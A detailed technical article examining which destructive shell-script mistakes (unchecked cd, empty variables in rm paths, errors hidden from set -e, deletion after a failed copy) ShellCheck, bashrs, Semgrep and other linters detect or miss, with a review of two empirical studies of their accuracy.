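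ShellCheck is right not to report SC2115 for `rm -rf "$dir"`, because the command deletes nothing if `dir` is empty. But `rm -rf "$HOME"` is dangerous when the variable has its normal value, because it deletes the user's home directory. ShellCheck does warn about `rm -rf "$HOME/"`, but only that the path could become `/`. Its suggested fix, `rm -rf "${HOME:?}/"`, silences the warning but still deletes the home directory.

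The danger SC2115 describes for `"$dir/"` is smaller than it sounds on most Linux systems, because GNU `rm` will not delete `/` itself by default. This default does not stop the Steam command, because the shell replaces `/*` with names such as `/home` and `/usr` before `rm` starts.

`find "$dir/" -delete` has no such protection in ShellCheck. `find` searches a directory and everything below it, and `-delete` removes what it finds, so an empty `dir` makes it start at the root. ShellCheck does have a warning that can involve `-delete`, SC2146, for commands like this one:

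```
find . -name '*.tmp' -o -name '*.bak' -delete
```

SC2146 flags commands such as `find . -name '*.tmp' -o -name '*.bak' -delete`. The `-o` means "or", but `-delete` applies only to the condition next to it, so the command deletes the `.bak` files and leaves the `.tmp` files in place. `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` is more harmful because it runs `-delete` before checking the name, and so deletes everything. It doesn't fit the pattern for SC2146, which requires an `-o`.

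`mv draft.txt report.txt` replaces an existing `report.txt`, normally without asking. ShellCheck reports an error for `mv draft.txt`, which has no destination and would fail anyway. `git clean -fdx` deletes every file in a project that the version control program Git does not track, including files the author told Git to ignore, such as local settings. Git cannot restore these files because it has no copies of them. Whether the first `mv` command or the `git` command destroys anything depends on which files exist, which a linter cannot determine from the text of the commands.

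### Variables that the script never sets

An empty variable often results from a misspelled name. SC2154 warns about variables that a script uses but never assigns. It isn't limited to `rm` or to a list of paths, so it can catch deletions that SC2115 misses. In `rm -rf "$targt/cache"`, an empty `targt` leaves the path `/cache`, which is not on SC2115's list, but SC2154 reports that the script never assigns `targt`.

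SC2154 also helps when the shell reads a longer variable name than the author intended. Suppose a script sets `user` and then deletes an old copy of that user's data:

```
user=alice
rm -rf "/srv/$user_old"
```

Underscores are allowed in variable names, so the shell looks for a variable called `user_old`. That variable doesn't exist, so `rm` deletes all of `/srv`. SC2115 does not apply because `/srv` is not on its list, which leaves SC2154 as the only one of the three warnings that reveals the mistake. The correct form is `"/srv/${user}_old"`.

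By default, ShellCheck warns about unassigned variables only if their names contain at least one lowercase letter. It reports `foo` and `kFOO`, but not `FOO`, so `rm -rf "$TARGT/cache"` gets no warning. The optional check `check-unassigned-uppercase`, available since version 0.7.0, covers uppercase names as well. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, `-o all` enables all optional checks. For a script that deletes files, the added coverage seems worth a few superfluous warnings about variables from the environment.

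Neither version would have found the Steam bug. The script does assign `STEAMROOT`, and SC2154 does not check whether the assigned value is empty.

There are other limits. ShellCheck deliberately makes no attempt to follow assignments whose text only exists at run time, such as `eval var=value` or a `source` command with a computed file name, so it can report a variable that does have a value. In the other direction, version 0.7.2 stopped treating a variable as unassigned if it appears in a `-z` or `-n` test, which checks whether a string is empty. That is reasonable when the script acts on the result, but a script can also print a message and carry on:

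```
[ -z "$dir" ] && echo "dir is empty"
rm -rf "$dir/cache"
```

Ubuntu's comparison shows that ShellCheck began reporting unassigned variables inside arrays, as in `x=($foo)`, in version 0.11.0.

ShellCheck's documentation offers several ways to silence SC2154 when a script's author knows that a variable has a value, including using `${var:?}` and declaring the variable at the start with `var=""`. If `target` turns out to have no value, `rm -rf "${target:?}/cache"` stops with an error, whereas with `target=""` at the start, `rm -rf "$target/cache"` can delete `/cache`.

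## Does ShellCheck notice that cd or another earlier command may fail?

An `rm` command with correct quotes and a sensible path still deletes the wrong files if the shell is in the wrong directory. ShellCheck's *SC2164* gives this example:

```
cd generated_files
rm -r *.c
```

The script is supposed to delete C source files that another program generated. If `generated_files` does not exist, `cd` fails and `rm` runs in the directory the shell was already in. If that directory holds handwritten source files, `rm` deletes them. A misspelled path, a missing permission or a broken symbolic link also makes `cd` fail.

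The usual repair is `cd generated_files || exit`, which ends the script if `cd` fails. Without a number, `exit` returns the status of the last command, so the script reports a failure to whatever started it. Inside a function, `|| return` ends only the function and passes the failure status to its caller. Another possibility is a subshell, a copy of the shell that runs the commands in parentheses:

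```
( cd generated_files && rm -r *.c )
```

The change of directory applies only inside the parentheses, so the rest of the script continues in the original directory. The parentheses don't stop `rm` from running after a failed `cd`, so `( cd generated_files; rm -r *.c )` would then delete the same files as the first version, and ShellCheck still warns about it.

### When SC2164 applies

According to Holen's *ShellCheck.Analytics*, the source file that contains the check, SC2164 has the severity "warning" and covers `cd`, `pushd` and `popd`. The last two keep a list of visited directories. The check ignores what the script does afterwards, so a script that consists only of `popd` triggers it too.

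ShellCheck exempts paths made up only of slashes, `.` and `..` from SC2164, presumably because `cd ..` hardly ever fails. But a successful `cd` can also be dangerous. `cd /` followed by `rm -rf *` doesn't trigger SC2164, because `/` is exempt, or SC2114, because the argument of `rm` is just `*`.

There is also no warning if `cd` is to the left of `&&` or `||`, or if it is the condition of an `if`, `while` or `until`. This is right for `if cd build; then rm -rf *; fi`, where `rm` runs only after a successful `cd`. It is wrong here:

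```
cd build && make; rm -rf *
```

In `cd build && make; rm ...`, the `&&` connects only `cd` and `make`. If `build` does not exist, the shell skips `make` but still runs `rm` in the old directory. ShellCheck gives no SC2164 warning because `cd` is to the left of `&&`. Putting `cd build || exit` on its own line prevents this.

A script that only prints an error message when `cd` fails has the same gap. With `cd foo || echo "Failure"`, it prints the message and continues in the wrong directory, and ShellCheck again gives no SC2164 warning. For scripts that should explain why they stopped, DeepSource's *Use cd ... || exit in case cd fails* recommends `cd foo || { echo "Failure"; exit 1; }`. The `1` is needed because a plain `exit` would return the status of `echo`, which is zero.

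Holen's code also applies the exemption to everything inside a group to the left of `&&` or `||`. `{ cd build; rm -rf *; } && echo done` therefore gets no SC2164 warning, even though `rm` runs whether or not `cd` succeeds. If `cd` fails, the command empties the current directory and prints "done".

Even the recommended `|| return` can leave a script unprotected:

```
enter_build() { cd build || return; }
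enter_build
rm -rf *
```

The function returns a failure status, but the second line doesn't check it. SC2164 does not apply to `enter_build`, because it covers only the three built-in commands. The call needs its own `|| exit`.

### When `cd` succeeds but goes to the wrong place

`cd "$dir" || exit 1` depends on `cd` failing when something is wrong. *Unspecified behaviour for cd "" causes a safety issue* (Clare, 2016) points out that many scripts use this line for safety, but that it may do nothing when `dir` is empty. At the time, POSIX did not specify what `cd ""` should do. Bash and `dash` normally stayed in the current directory and returned zero, while recent versions of `ksh` reported an error.

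When someone proposed on a mailing list that Bash should report an error too, its maintainer replied that it definitely should in POSIX mode, since POSIX would require it (Ramey, 2024, *cd"": Shouldn't it fail?*). According to Bash's *CHANGES 5.3*, an empty directory name is now an error. A user reported this as a possible bug, but Ramey (2025) replied that it was not one. The same user found that `zsh`, `dash` and `osh` still seemed to accept an empty name. FreeBSD's `sh` also changed in July 2025. Li (2025), in *sh(1): Do not interpret chdir to "" as equivalent to chdir*, called the old behaviour "potentially dangerous".

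Leaving out the quotes is worse, because the shell then drops the empty value and `cd`, with no argument, changes to the user's home directory. If the next line is `rm -rf *`, it deletes every non-hidden file and directory there. The table assumes that `dir` is empty and that `|| exit` follows each command.

| Command | Bash before 5.3 | Bash 5.3 | Finding about the `cd` line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd "$dir"` | stays in the current directory | error, script ends | none |
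| `cd $dir` | home directory | home directory | SC2086 |
| `cd "$dir/"` | root directory | root directory | none |
| `cd "${dir:?}"` | error, script ends | error, script ends | none |

SC2086 recommends quoting the variable. If the variable is empty, the quotes prevent `cd` from moving to the home directory, but in older versions of Bash `cd` then stays in the current directory. The `:?` guard works in all versions.

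The `CDPATH` environment variable can also redirect `cd`. It lists directories in which `cd` looks for its target, according to Arch Linux's copy of the POSIX manual. If a user exports a `CDPATH` containing a projects folder, `cd build` may enter a `build` directory there instead of the one next to the script. A commenter on Clare's report noted that values such as `-` and `-P` also cause trouble, because `cd` treats the first as the previous directory and the second as an option. For relative paths, the text accepted for POSIX recommends `CDPATH= cd -P "./$dir"`, which turns off the `CDPATH` search for that command and puts `./` before the name. The command still needs `|| exit` in case the directory is missing.

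### Returning with `cd ..`

Scripts that work through several directories often enter each one and then go back up:

```
for dir in */; do
  cd "$dir"
  rm -f *.png
  cd ..
done
```

Suppose this loop runs in `/home/alice/photos`, which contains `april`, `june` and `may`, and the user has no permission to enter `april`. The shell expands `*/` once, before the loop starts, so it tries the same three names even if the current directory changes.

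| Directory to enter | Result of `cd` | Where `rm` runs | After `cd ..` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `april` | no permission | `/home/alice/photos` | `/home/alice` |
| `june` | not found | `/home/alice` | `/home` |
| `may` | not found | `/home` | `/` |

If one `cd` fails, every later `rm` runs in the wrong directory. ShellCheck reports SC2164 for `cd "$dir"`. It also reports SC2103 for a `cd ..` or `cd -` that follows a plain `cd` in the same block. SC2103 has only the severity "info" and recommends a subshell, so that the script does not have to go back. ShellCheck no longer reports SC2103 once the first `cd` has a check such as `|| exit`.

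```
for dir in */; do
  ( cd "$dir" || exit
    rm -f *.png )
done
```

`exit` now ends only the subshell. The loop skips `april`, and the next pass starts in `photos`. Variables set in a subshell are lost when it ends. If the loop sets variables for later use, `cd "$dir" || continue` skips the directory without a subshell.

### What `set -e` changes

A script with `set -e` normally stops at a failed `cd`, so ShellCheck turns off SC2164 and SC2103 if the option appears anywhere in the script. According to ShellCheck's documentation, the option "won't necessarily prevent the issue". `set -e` could come after the deletion, or the script could cancel it with `set +e`. Janetakis, in *Respecting the cd or exit Pattern Suggested by ShellCheck SC2164*, recommends keeping `|| exit` because people sometimes turn the option off around an expected error and forget to turn it back on.

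ShellCheck also accepts `-e` in a script's first line, as in `#!/bin/bash -e`. That option takes effect if the user runs the script directly, as in `./clean.sh`. If the user runs `bash clean.sh` instead, Bash treats the first line as a comment and continues after errors, but ShellCheck's result is the same.

Bash also ignores `set -e` in certain places, including commands to the left of `&&` or `||` and the conditions of `if` and `while`. This extends to the inside of a function, as one of Holen's examples shows:

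```
set -e
func() { cp *.txt ~/backup; rm *.txt; }
func && echo ok
```

If the backup disk is full, `cp` fails, but Bash ignores the failure because the call to `func` is to the left of `&&`. It then deletes the originals and prints "ok". With `func` on its own line, the script would have stopped at `cp`. An optional check, `check-set-e-suppressed`, reports such calls as SC2310. It covers only functions, so `{ cp *.txt ~/backup; rm *.txt; } && echo ok` carries the same risk but doesn't trigger SC2310. The check also reports functions called inside a command substitution as SC2311. Bash turns `set -e` off there unless the script has set `inherit_errexit` or POSIX mode.

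A leading `!`, which reverses a command's exit status, has a similar effect. Suppose a script should not delete a cache while a backup is running:

```
set -e
! pgrep backup
rm -rf cache
```

In a script that uses `set -e`, a programmer may expect `! pgrep` to stop the script if it finds the process, because `!` turns `pgrep`'s success into a failure. The script continues, because `set -e` does not apply to a command with `!` in front. ShellCheck's *SC2251* covers this mistake and recommends adding `|| exit 1`.

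### Failures hidden by other commands

`set -e` also cannot respond to a failure that the shell has replaced with a success. ShellCheck's *SC2155* explains how this happens with `export`, `local` and `readonly`. Each is a command with its own exit status, and it normally succeeds even if the command that supplies the value fails. This can combine with the old behaviour of `cd ""`:

```
set -e
readonly work="$(mktemp -d)"
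cd "$work"
rm -rf *
```

`mktemp -d` creates a temporary directory and prints its name. If it fails because the disk is full, `work` is empty, but `readonly` returns zero and the script continues. Before version 5.3, Bash stays in the current directory when `cd` gets an empty argument, so `rm` empties that directory. ShellCheck's only warning about this is SC2155, because `set -e` turns off SC2164. Writing `work="$(mktemp -d)"` first and `readonly work` on the next line fixes the problem, because a plain assignment returns the status of `mktemp`, so `set -e` can stop the script.

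Arch Linux's build scripts contained a similar line, `readonly TMPDIR="$(mktemp ...)"`, which Klausen split after ShellCheck 0.7.2 reported it. The warning, SC2155, would be the same for any other command in the parentheses because it concerns the declaration. In a script without `set -e`, splitting the line removes the warning but does not stop the script when `mktemp` fails. SC2155 makes an exception for `local -r`, because declaring and assigning separately would take three commands.

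A command substitution in an argument can hide a failure too. ShellCheck illustrates this with a script that unpacks configuration files into a chroot:

```
set -e
cd "$(get_chroot_dir)/etc"
tar xf "${config}"
```

If `get_chroot_dir` fails and prints nothing, the second line becomes `cd "/etc"`, which succeeds, and `tar` overwrites the host system's configuration. The optional check `check-extra-masked-returns` reports the substitution as SC2312, with severity "info". As with `mktemp`, the fix is to assign the output to a variable first. ShellCheck's documentation also gives a more cautious version, which stops the script after the assignment unless `dir` names an existing directory, using a line such as `test -d "$dir" || exit 1`. This test also catches a `get_chroot_dir` that prints nothing but returns zero, which `set -e` alone would miss.

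SC2312 also applies to pipelines. In `a | b`, the shell normally returns only the status of `b`, so ShellCheck reports `a` unless the script uses `set -o pipefail`, which makes the pipeline fail if either command does. The check doesn't test whether the script acts on the status. In Holen's tests, a plain assignment such as `x=$(false)true` passes even without `set -e`, so a script can pass SC2312 and still ignore every failure.

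### Failures without a check

For most commands, ShellCheck does not report that a script ignores a failure. ShellCheck's index of warnings has no counterpart to SC2164 for a failed `mkdir`, `mktemp`, download or copy. This includes one of the simplest ways to lose data:

```
cp -r photos /mnt/backup
rm -r photos
```

A script might run `cp -r photos /mnt/backup` and then `rm -r photos` on the next line. If the backup disk fills up halfway, `cp` fails, but `rm` still runs and deletes the only complete copy. ShellCheck reports nothing because each command is correct by itself. Writing `cp -r photos /mnt/backup && rm -r photos` runs the deletion only if the copy succeeds. `set -e` would also stop the two-line version before the deletion, so it is worth using despite its exceptions.

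A download can fail in the same way:

```
curl -fo site.tar "$url"
rm -r site
tar xf site.tar
```

If `curl` cannot reach the server, the script deletes the old website and has no new one to unpack.

With `mkdir`, the failure can be harder to see because the next command succeeds:

```
mkdir scratch
cd scratch || exit
rm -rf *
```

The author expects `scratch` to be new and to contain only the script's own files. If a directory of that name already exists, `mkdir` fails, `cd` enters it, and `rm` deletes its contents. The check on `cd` does not help because `cd` succeeds. Using `mkdir scratch || exit` stops the script before it reaches `rm`. Adding `-p` would defeat this check, because `mkdir -p` succeeds if the directory already exists.

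Some fixes for SC2164 check `cd` but leave the command before it unchecked. Berger added `|| exit 1` to the `cd` commands in several Linux test scripts because of this warning. One script downloads a project with `git clone` and then enters its directory. The new check stops the script if the download fails and no directory exists. But if a copy remains from an earlier run, `git clone` fails, `cd` succeeds, and the script builds the old version.

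## What do other shell linters add?

ShellCheck doesn't warn about `rm -rf "$HOME"`, `git clean -fdx` or a deletion that follows a failed copy. Other tools that read shell code without running it mostly miss these too, because they check for different kinds of mistakes. The table shows which of them have a rule about deletion, overwriting or a failed `cd`.

| Tool | What it checks | Relevant rule |
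|---|---|---|
| `bash -n` | Bash syntax | none |
| shfmt | syntax, while reformatting a script | none |
| checkbashisms | features that plain `sh` may lack | none |
| bashate | layout and some outdated syntax | none |
| Shellharden | quoting | none |
| Semgrep | patterns that users write | only if a user writes one |
| hadolint | Dockerfiles | ShellCheck's rules |
| actionlint | GitHub workflow files | ShellCheck's rules |
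| PSScriptAnalyzer | PowerShell scripts | none for the path given to `Remove-Item` |
| bashrs | its own version of ShellCheck's rules, and others | SC2115, SC2164, SC2094 |

SC2094 is a ShellCheck warning about commands that read and write the same file, such as `sort names.txt > names.txt`. The shell empties `names.txt` before `sort` can read it.

### Syntax, portability and style

`bash -n script.sh` parses a script without running it. `rm -rf $dir/*` passes this check because it is valid Bash. A syntax check can still prevent damage, since Bash normally reads and runs a script one command at a time. If a script deletes an old website on line 10 and has an `if` without a closing `fi` on line 40, Bash deletes the website before it reaches the error. The formatter shfmt has its own parser and also reports such errors. ShellCheck reports them too, so `bash -n` and shfmt don't add much for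 someone who already uses ShellCheck.

Debian's *checkbashisms* searches `sh` scripts for features that POSIX does not require. Debian's list of patterns includes nothing on `rm`, `mv` or `cp`. It does include `pushd` and `popd`, but only because they are not portable. Even so, a portability mistake can destroy data:

```
#!/bin/sh
cp -r photos /mnt/backup &> backup.log && rm -r photos
```

In Bash, `&>` sends all of `cp`'s output to a file, and `rm` runs only if the copy succeeds. `dash`, which is `/bin/sh` on Debian, runs `cp` in the background because of the `&`, then creates an empty `backup.log`. Because that succeeds, `rm` starts deleting the photos while `cp` is still copying them. checkbashisms reports the `&>`, and ShellCheck also warns about it in an `sh` script.

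checkbashisms finds such features with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The code by Braakman, Rodin and Gilbey (2003) first removes comments and, for most patterns, quoted strings, so `echo "use &> here"` does not trigger a warning. Its exit status needs some care. For a script whose first line names Bash, a status of 4 means that checkbashisms found no Bash features, which has nothing to do with danger.

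The *bashate* linter enforces a common style for the shell scripts of OpenStack, a collection of software for running cloud servers. Most of its checks cover formatting, such as trailing spaces, indents that are not a multiple of four, and lines longer than 79 columns. E040 reports the errors that `bash -n` finds. E042, like ShellCheck's SC2155, reports `local` declarations that hide errors. Its description mentions only `local`, so it probably misses a line such as `readonly work="$(mktemp -d)"`.

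### Repairing quotes

Shellharden shows a script with its suggested quotes in colour, or prints a rewritten version if the user adds `--transform`. Its documentation presents this as something that ShellCheck cannot do, although ShellCheck can now print many of its fixes as a patch. Shellharden has no rule about `rm`, but it can repair a test that is supposed to protect one:

```
[ -n $dir ] && rm -rf "$dir"/*
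```

`-n` tests whether a string has any characters. If `dir` is empty, the shell drops the unquoted variable and runs `[ -n ]`, which is true, so `rm` starts deleting everything in the root directory. According to *Safe ways to do things in bash*, Shellharden's guide, Shellharden replaces `-n` tests with string comparisons. The test becomes `[ "$dir" != "" ]`, which is false when `dir` is empty, so `rm` doesn't run. ShellCheck reports SC2115 for both versions.

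Shellharden requires quotes in more places than ShellCheck does. For instance, it does not accept `for i in $(seq 1 10)`, but quoting the substitution makes the loop run once, with all ten numbers in a single string. Its `--transform` option, which adds the quotes, also breaks other scripts that rely on word splitting, such as one that deletes a list of files with `rm -- $duplicates`. For this reason, Shellharden's documentation warns users not to apply `--transform` "blindly".

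### Rules that users write themselves

Semgrep searches code in many languages for patterns that its users define. With its Bash support, a project could add the missing warning about `git clean`:

```
rules:
  - id: git-clean
    languages: [bash]
    severity: WARNING
    message: Git cannot restore the files this deletes.
    pattern: git clean ...
```

The three dots stand for any arguments, so the rule also matches `git clean -n`, which only lists the files that Git would delete. A narrower pattern can miss the same command written differently. When *Scanning Shell Scripts With Semgrep* (Jambon, 2021) introduced the Bash support, Semgrep did not treat `set -eu` and `set -u -e` as equivalent. A pattern for `rm -rf ...` would presumably have missed `rm -r -f build` for the same reason. Patterns also could not match redirections such as `cmd > file`, which ruled out a check for one of the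 most common ways to overwrite a file. Semgrep could parse about 92% of shell code at the time. Some of this may have improved since, but Semgrep's *Supported languages* still classes Bash as experimental, a level for which *Language maturity levels* warns of limited functionality.

Semgrep's public collection has eight rules for Bash. They cover problems such as unquoted variables, a changed `IFS`, and code that a script downloads with `curl` and runs directly, but none covers deletion. The rule for unquoted variables skips names that begin with an underscore, so that authors can mark where they want word splitting. It therefore gives no warning for `rm -r $_target`. The rule *bash.lang.best-practice.iteration-over-ls-output.iteration-over-ls-output* covers loops over the output of `ls` and links to ShellCheck's page on the same mistake.

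AWS also publishes sixteen checks for shell code in *Shell detectors*. They include checks for unquoted arrays and for misuse of `sudo` with redirections, but none for deletion or a failed `cd`.

### Shell code in other files, and PowerShell

Many shell commands are in files that ShellCheck cannot read directly. hadolint extracts them from the `RUN` instructions in a Dockerfile, which describes how to build a container image, and actionlint extracts them from the `run` steps in a GitHub workflow file. Both tools pass the commands to ShellCheck, so its gaps remain. Accidental deletion seems a greater concern in workflow files. A bad `rm` in a Dockerfile normally damages only the image being built, while a workflow may run on a company's own server, where files remain from one run to the next.

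CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, also runs ShellCheck, and the profile the user chooses affects which dangerous commands it reports. The "Chill" profile reports only findings with a severity of "warning" or higher, which hides SC2086. The "Assertive" profile reports all severities.

PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, deletes files with `Remove-Item`. Microsoft's linter for it, PSScriptAnalyzer, has no built-in rule that checks which path this command receives. The closest rule checks whether user-written functions whose names start with a verb like `Remove` support `-WhatIf`, an option that shows what a command would do without doing it. PowerShell does not split a variable at spaces when passing it to `Remove-Item`, so missing quotes are much less dangerous than in Bash. An empty variable is just as dangerous, because `Remove-Item "$dir/*" -Recurse` deletes from the root of the current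 drive if `dir` is empty.

### The same warning in ShellCheck and bashrs

bashrs is a shell linter written in Rust, with new releases in 2026. bashrs' *Linter Rules Reference* lists 385 rules under ShellCheck's codes, including SC2115 for `rm` and SC2164 for `cd`. But the same code does not guarantee the same result. In version 6.66.0, the source code of bashrs looks for an unchecked `cd` with this regular expression:

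```
\bcd\s+([^\s;&|]+)
```

The rule's pattern matches the letters `cd` at the beginning of a word, then white space, then at least one character that is not a space, a semicolon, `&` or `|`. The rule checks one line at a time and skips lines that start with `#` or contain `|| exit`, `|| return` or `&&` followed by a space. A comment in the code reads "simple detection - enhancement needed". ShellCheck instead looks in its syntax tree for a command named `cd` and checks whether the script tests its result. SaSh, an experimental analyser from Lazarek and colleagues, goes further and simulates what a script would do.

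The table compares the two linters on lines where they should differ, assuming a script without `set -e`. One of bashrs's tests confirms its result for `cd ../..`. The other results follow from the source code.

| Line | ShellCheck SC2164 | bashrs SC2164 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p build && cd build` | yes | no | bashrs skips lines with `&&`. |
| `pushd build` | yes | no | The expression covers only `cd`. |
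| `if cd build; then` | no | yes | bashrs does not check for `if`. |
| `cd ../..` | no | yes | ShellCheck exempts such paths. |
| `gzip -cd backup.gz` | no | yes | The option `-cd` looks like the command. |
| `echo "Run cd build first"` | no | yes | bashrs also searches quoted text. |

The first row is the most dangerous. Suppose the next line is `rm -rf *`, and `mkdir` fails because a file named `build` already exists. The shell skips `cd`, and `rm` empties the current directory. ShellCheck warns about the `cd` because it is to the right of `&&`, where nothing checks whether it succeeded.

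The simpler rule in bashrs occasionally catches an unsafe line that ShellCheck misses. It reports `cd build || echo "Failure"` because the line has no `|| exit`, while ShellCheck accepts any command after `||`. But bashrs also reports `cd build || { echo "Failure"; exit 1; }`, which is safe.

Searching text without parsing it can be a deliberate choice. Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) uses Semgrep's text mode for many of its rules, even though that mode also finds matches in comments. The security company accepts a few false positives if they help it avoid missing a critical bug. The text search in bashrs's SC2164 also misses problems. It gives no warning for `cd build # TODO: add || exit`, because the comment contains the text that the rule accepts as a check.

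bashrs also attaches a fix to the warning, and for a directory name with a space, the fix breaks the command. In `cd "old logs"`, the regular expression stops at the space and matches only `cd "old`. The fix adds `|| exit` at that point:

```
cd "old || exit logs"
```

The shell now looks for a directory named `old || exit logs`. `cd` fails, and the script runs its next line in the directory it was already in. Running bashrs again would not reveal the problem, because the line now contains `|| exit`. None of the rule's ten tests uses a path with a space. According to an earlier description, bashrs goes beyond ShellCheck by "understanding the full AST" (the syntax tree), but this rule does not use one.

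Some of bashrs's rules can make a script more destructive. IDEM001 recommends adding `-p` to `mkdir` so that a script can run twice without an error. This defeats a guard such as `mkdir scratch || exit`, which keeps a script from emptying a directory that already exists. bashrs correctly lists this change among those that are safe only under certain assumptions, but also lists it among those that are "guaranteed safe". IDEM002 recommends `ln -sf`, which replaces an existing file of the same name, and IDEM003 recommends `rm -f`, which suppresses confirmation prompts.

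By default, bashrs returns exit status 0 if a script has only warnings, such as SC2164 for an unchecked `cd`. A build system that checks only the exit status would therefore accept that script. ShellCheck would return 1 for it.

bashrs (2026) reports 9,824 tests and 94.16% line coverage for version 6.50.0. Line coverage is the share of bashrs's own code that runs during its tests, so it gives no indication of how often the warnings are correct. For SC2154, the warning about unassigned variables, bashrs promises "zero false positives on common shell patterns" since version 6.32.1, but does not name the scripts used to establish this. Before that version, bashrs reported loop variables as unassigned and missed assignments on indented lines.

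## How accurate is ShellCheck on real scripts?

To measure how many bugs a linter misses, researchers need scripts whose bugs they already know. Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 such scripts from web forums, code repositories and bug trackers. The scripts contain 116 documented bugs, and each comes with a corrected version. The team ran ShellCheck 0.11.0 on both the buggy and corrected versions and compared the results with those of SaSh, their own tool.

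The programs range from single commands to a 766-line backup script and include the Steam and Bumblebee scripts. Some of the bugs don't destroy data but make a script loop forever or skip part of its work.

### Results on 116 known bugs

Lazarek and colleagues turned on all of ShellCheck's optional checks. They counted a bug as found if ShellCheck gave any warning related to it, even one that did not describe the problem. In Ubuntu's backup manager, for example, a buggy condition always gives the same result. ShellCheck did not report that, but it advised against testing `$?`, the variable that holds the last exit status, so the researchers counted the bug as found.

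| Measure | ShellCheck | SaSh |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, of 116 | 42 (36.2%) | 115 (99.1%) |
| Programs with at least one bug found, of 61 | 19 (31%) | 60 (98%) |
| Bugs found without the MongoDB script, of 98 | 24 (24%) | 97 (99%) |
| Bugs found in rewritten programs, of 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Found bugs with the same warning after the fix | 7 of 42 | 0 of 115 |

Eighteen of ShellCheck's 42 hits come from one 15-line script that backs up a MongoDB database. Its author began comments with `//`, as in the C language, instead of `#`. A line like this one looks harmless:

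```
db=shop // the database to back up
```

But the shell treats `//` as a command and applies `db=shop` only to that command. The command fails because `//` is the root directory, and `db` is still empty on the next line. The study counts this one mistake as 18 bugs. Leaving this script out lowers ShellCheck's share from 36% to 24%.

Another twelve of the 116 bugs are in a 14-line startup file that breaks `PATH`, the list of directories the shell searches for programs. Presumably each later command the shell could no longer find counts as a bug. Lazarek and colleagues do not say whether ShellCheck found any of these.

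Counting programs instead of bugs avoids this problem because it gives each program equal weight. ShellCheck found something relevant in 19 of the 61 programs, or 31%. Even if the programs were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 44%.

### Is the comparison fair to ShellCheck?

The programs are not a random sample. Lazarek and colleagues chose them and also built SaSh, which looks for eight classes of bug they derived from a review of these same programs. SaSh's 115 hits therefore show how well it handles scripts its developers had already studied, and it would probably do worse on new ones. ShellCheck has a smaller advantage of the same kind, because it gained checks for the Steam and Bumblebee mistakes after those disasters.

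The collection is also biased against ShellCheck because people document a bug on a forum or in a bug tracker after it has caused trouble. If ShellCheck warns about a missing quotation mark and the programmer adds it before anyone runs the script, nobody reports a bug and the case can't enter the collection. According to Lazarek and colleagues, more than 60% of popular shell repositories on GitHub use ShellCheck, so it may have prevented many bugs that a study of this kind can't count.

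The scoring, on the other hand, favours ShellCheck, because a related warning helps only if the user reads it and works out what is wrong. Most users also don't turn on the optional checks, so they would see fewer of these warnings. The study's settings hid style findings, which ShellCheck shows by default, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the extra checks.

The study is good evidence that ShellCheck misses many bugs that have caused real damage, but it doesn't establish that ShellCheck finds 36% of the bugs in shell scripts generally.

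The test with rewritten programs could not have improved ShellCheck's score, because it used only bugs that ShellCheck had already caught. Lazarek and colleagues took the 19 programs in which ShellCheck had found something and changed the text while keeping the behaviour, including all 42 bugs. ShellCheck found none of these bugs in the rewritten programs. A fairer test would also have included rewritten versions of programs with the 74 bugs ShellCheck had missed, because it might have caught some of those in another form.

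Some of the rewrites are also more likely than others to occur in practice. A programmer could easily move the slash in the Steam script while tidying up. In the MongoDB script, Lazarek and colleagues put the mistaken comment marker in a variable, which nobody would do by accident. The test shows that ShellCheck recognises these bugs by how the code is written, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary differences in style cause ShellCheck to miss a bug.

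### Warnings in 1.3 million scripts

An older, much larger study, *Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022), collected 1,352,768 different Bash scripts from 516,659 public GitHub repositories, plus about 14,400 from the 1,000 most-starred shell repositories. Its severity table covers 1.32 million scripts from the larger collection. ShellCheck gave at least one finding above style level for 80.9% of these, and for 53.5% of the scripts from the popular repositories.

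The next table shows the share of scripts with each of the most common warnings. A dash means the warning is not among the five that Dong and colleagues list for that collection.

| Warning | Subject | All repositories | Popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC2164 | unchecked `cd` | 21.5% | 8.1% |
| SC2046 | unquoted command substitution | 20.9% | 9.5% |
| SC2162 | `read` without `-r`, which alters backslashes | 12% | – |
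| SC2155 | declaration that hides a failure | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| SC2068 | unquoted array | 6% | 2.6% |
| SC2128 | array used without an index | – | 3.2% |

Many scripts never change directory, so the share with an SC2164 warning is higher among those that do. In the larger collection, 38.1% of scripts use `cd`, and a few per cent use `pushd` or `popd`, which the warning also covers. About half of the scripts in that collection that change directory do so at least once in a way that ShellCheck considers unsafe. In the popular repositories, where only 20.2% of scripts use `cd`, the share is between a third and two fifths. Scripts from popular repositories therefore have fewer SC2164 warnings partly because they check `cd` more often and partly because they use it less.

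The 80.9% is probably too high for GitHub as a whole. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Dong and colleagues ran 25,000 queries, each for files within a narrow range of sizes. The search still missed any scripts beyond the first 1,000 in a range, probably including many short ones, since the number of results fell quickly for files above 10,000 bytes. Longer scripts tend to have more warnings (correlation 0.38), so missing short scripts makes warnings look more common than they are.

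A warning also doesn't prove that a script has a bug. Dong and colleagues describe the code ShellCheck flags as "code smells", meaning code that often goes with mistakes, and they did not check whether individual warnings were right. They call ShellCheck "a reliable ground truth" for measuring scripts. That may be good enough for comparing two collections, but it doesn't show how accurate ShellCheck is. The table would list SC2164 in 21.5% of scripts even if all of those scripts worked perfectly for their users.

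### Why the most familiar warning is missing

SC2086, the warning about unquoted variables, does not appear in the table. If the table is right, fewer than 6% of scripts in the larger collection had it, while 20.9% had SC2046, the equivalent warning for command substitutions. That is hard to believe, because assigning a variable is the most common language feature in the study, and SC2086 was far more frequent than SC2046 in the Bitcoin Core project.

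The master's thesis behind the study describes the method in more detail. Li (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Bash Language Usage in Github*, used ShellCheck 0.7.0 with this command:

```
shellcheck -f json -s bash -x <file_path>
```

The options set the output format and the Bash dialect, and let ShellCheck follow `source` commands. None of them excludes a warning or raises the severity threshold. According to the thesis, the ranking includes error, warning and info findings, and the thesis's example of a ShellCheck report is an info-level SC2086 finding. So ShellCheck did report SC2086, and under the stated rules the ranking should have included it.

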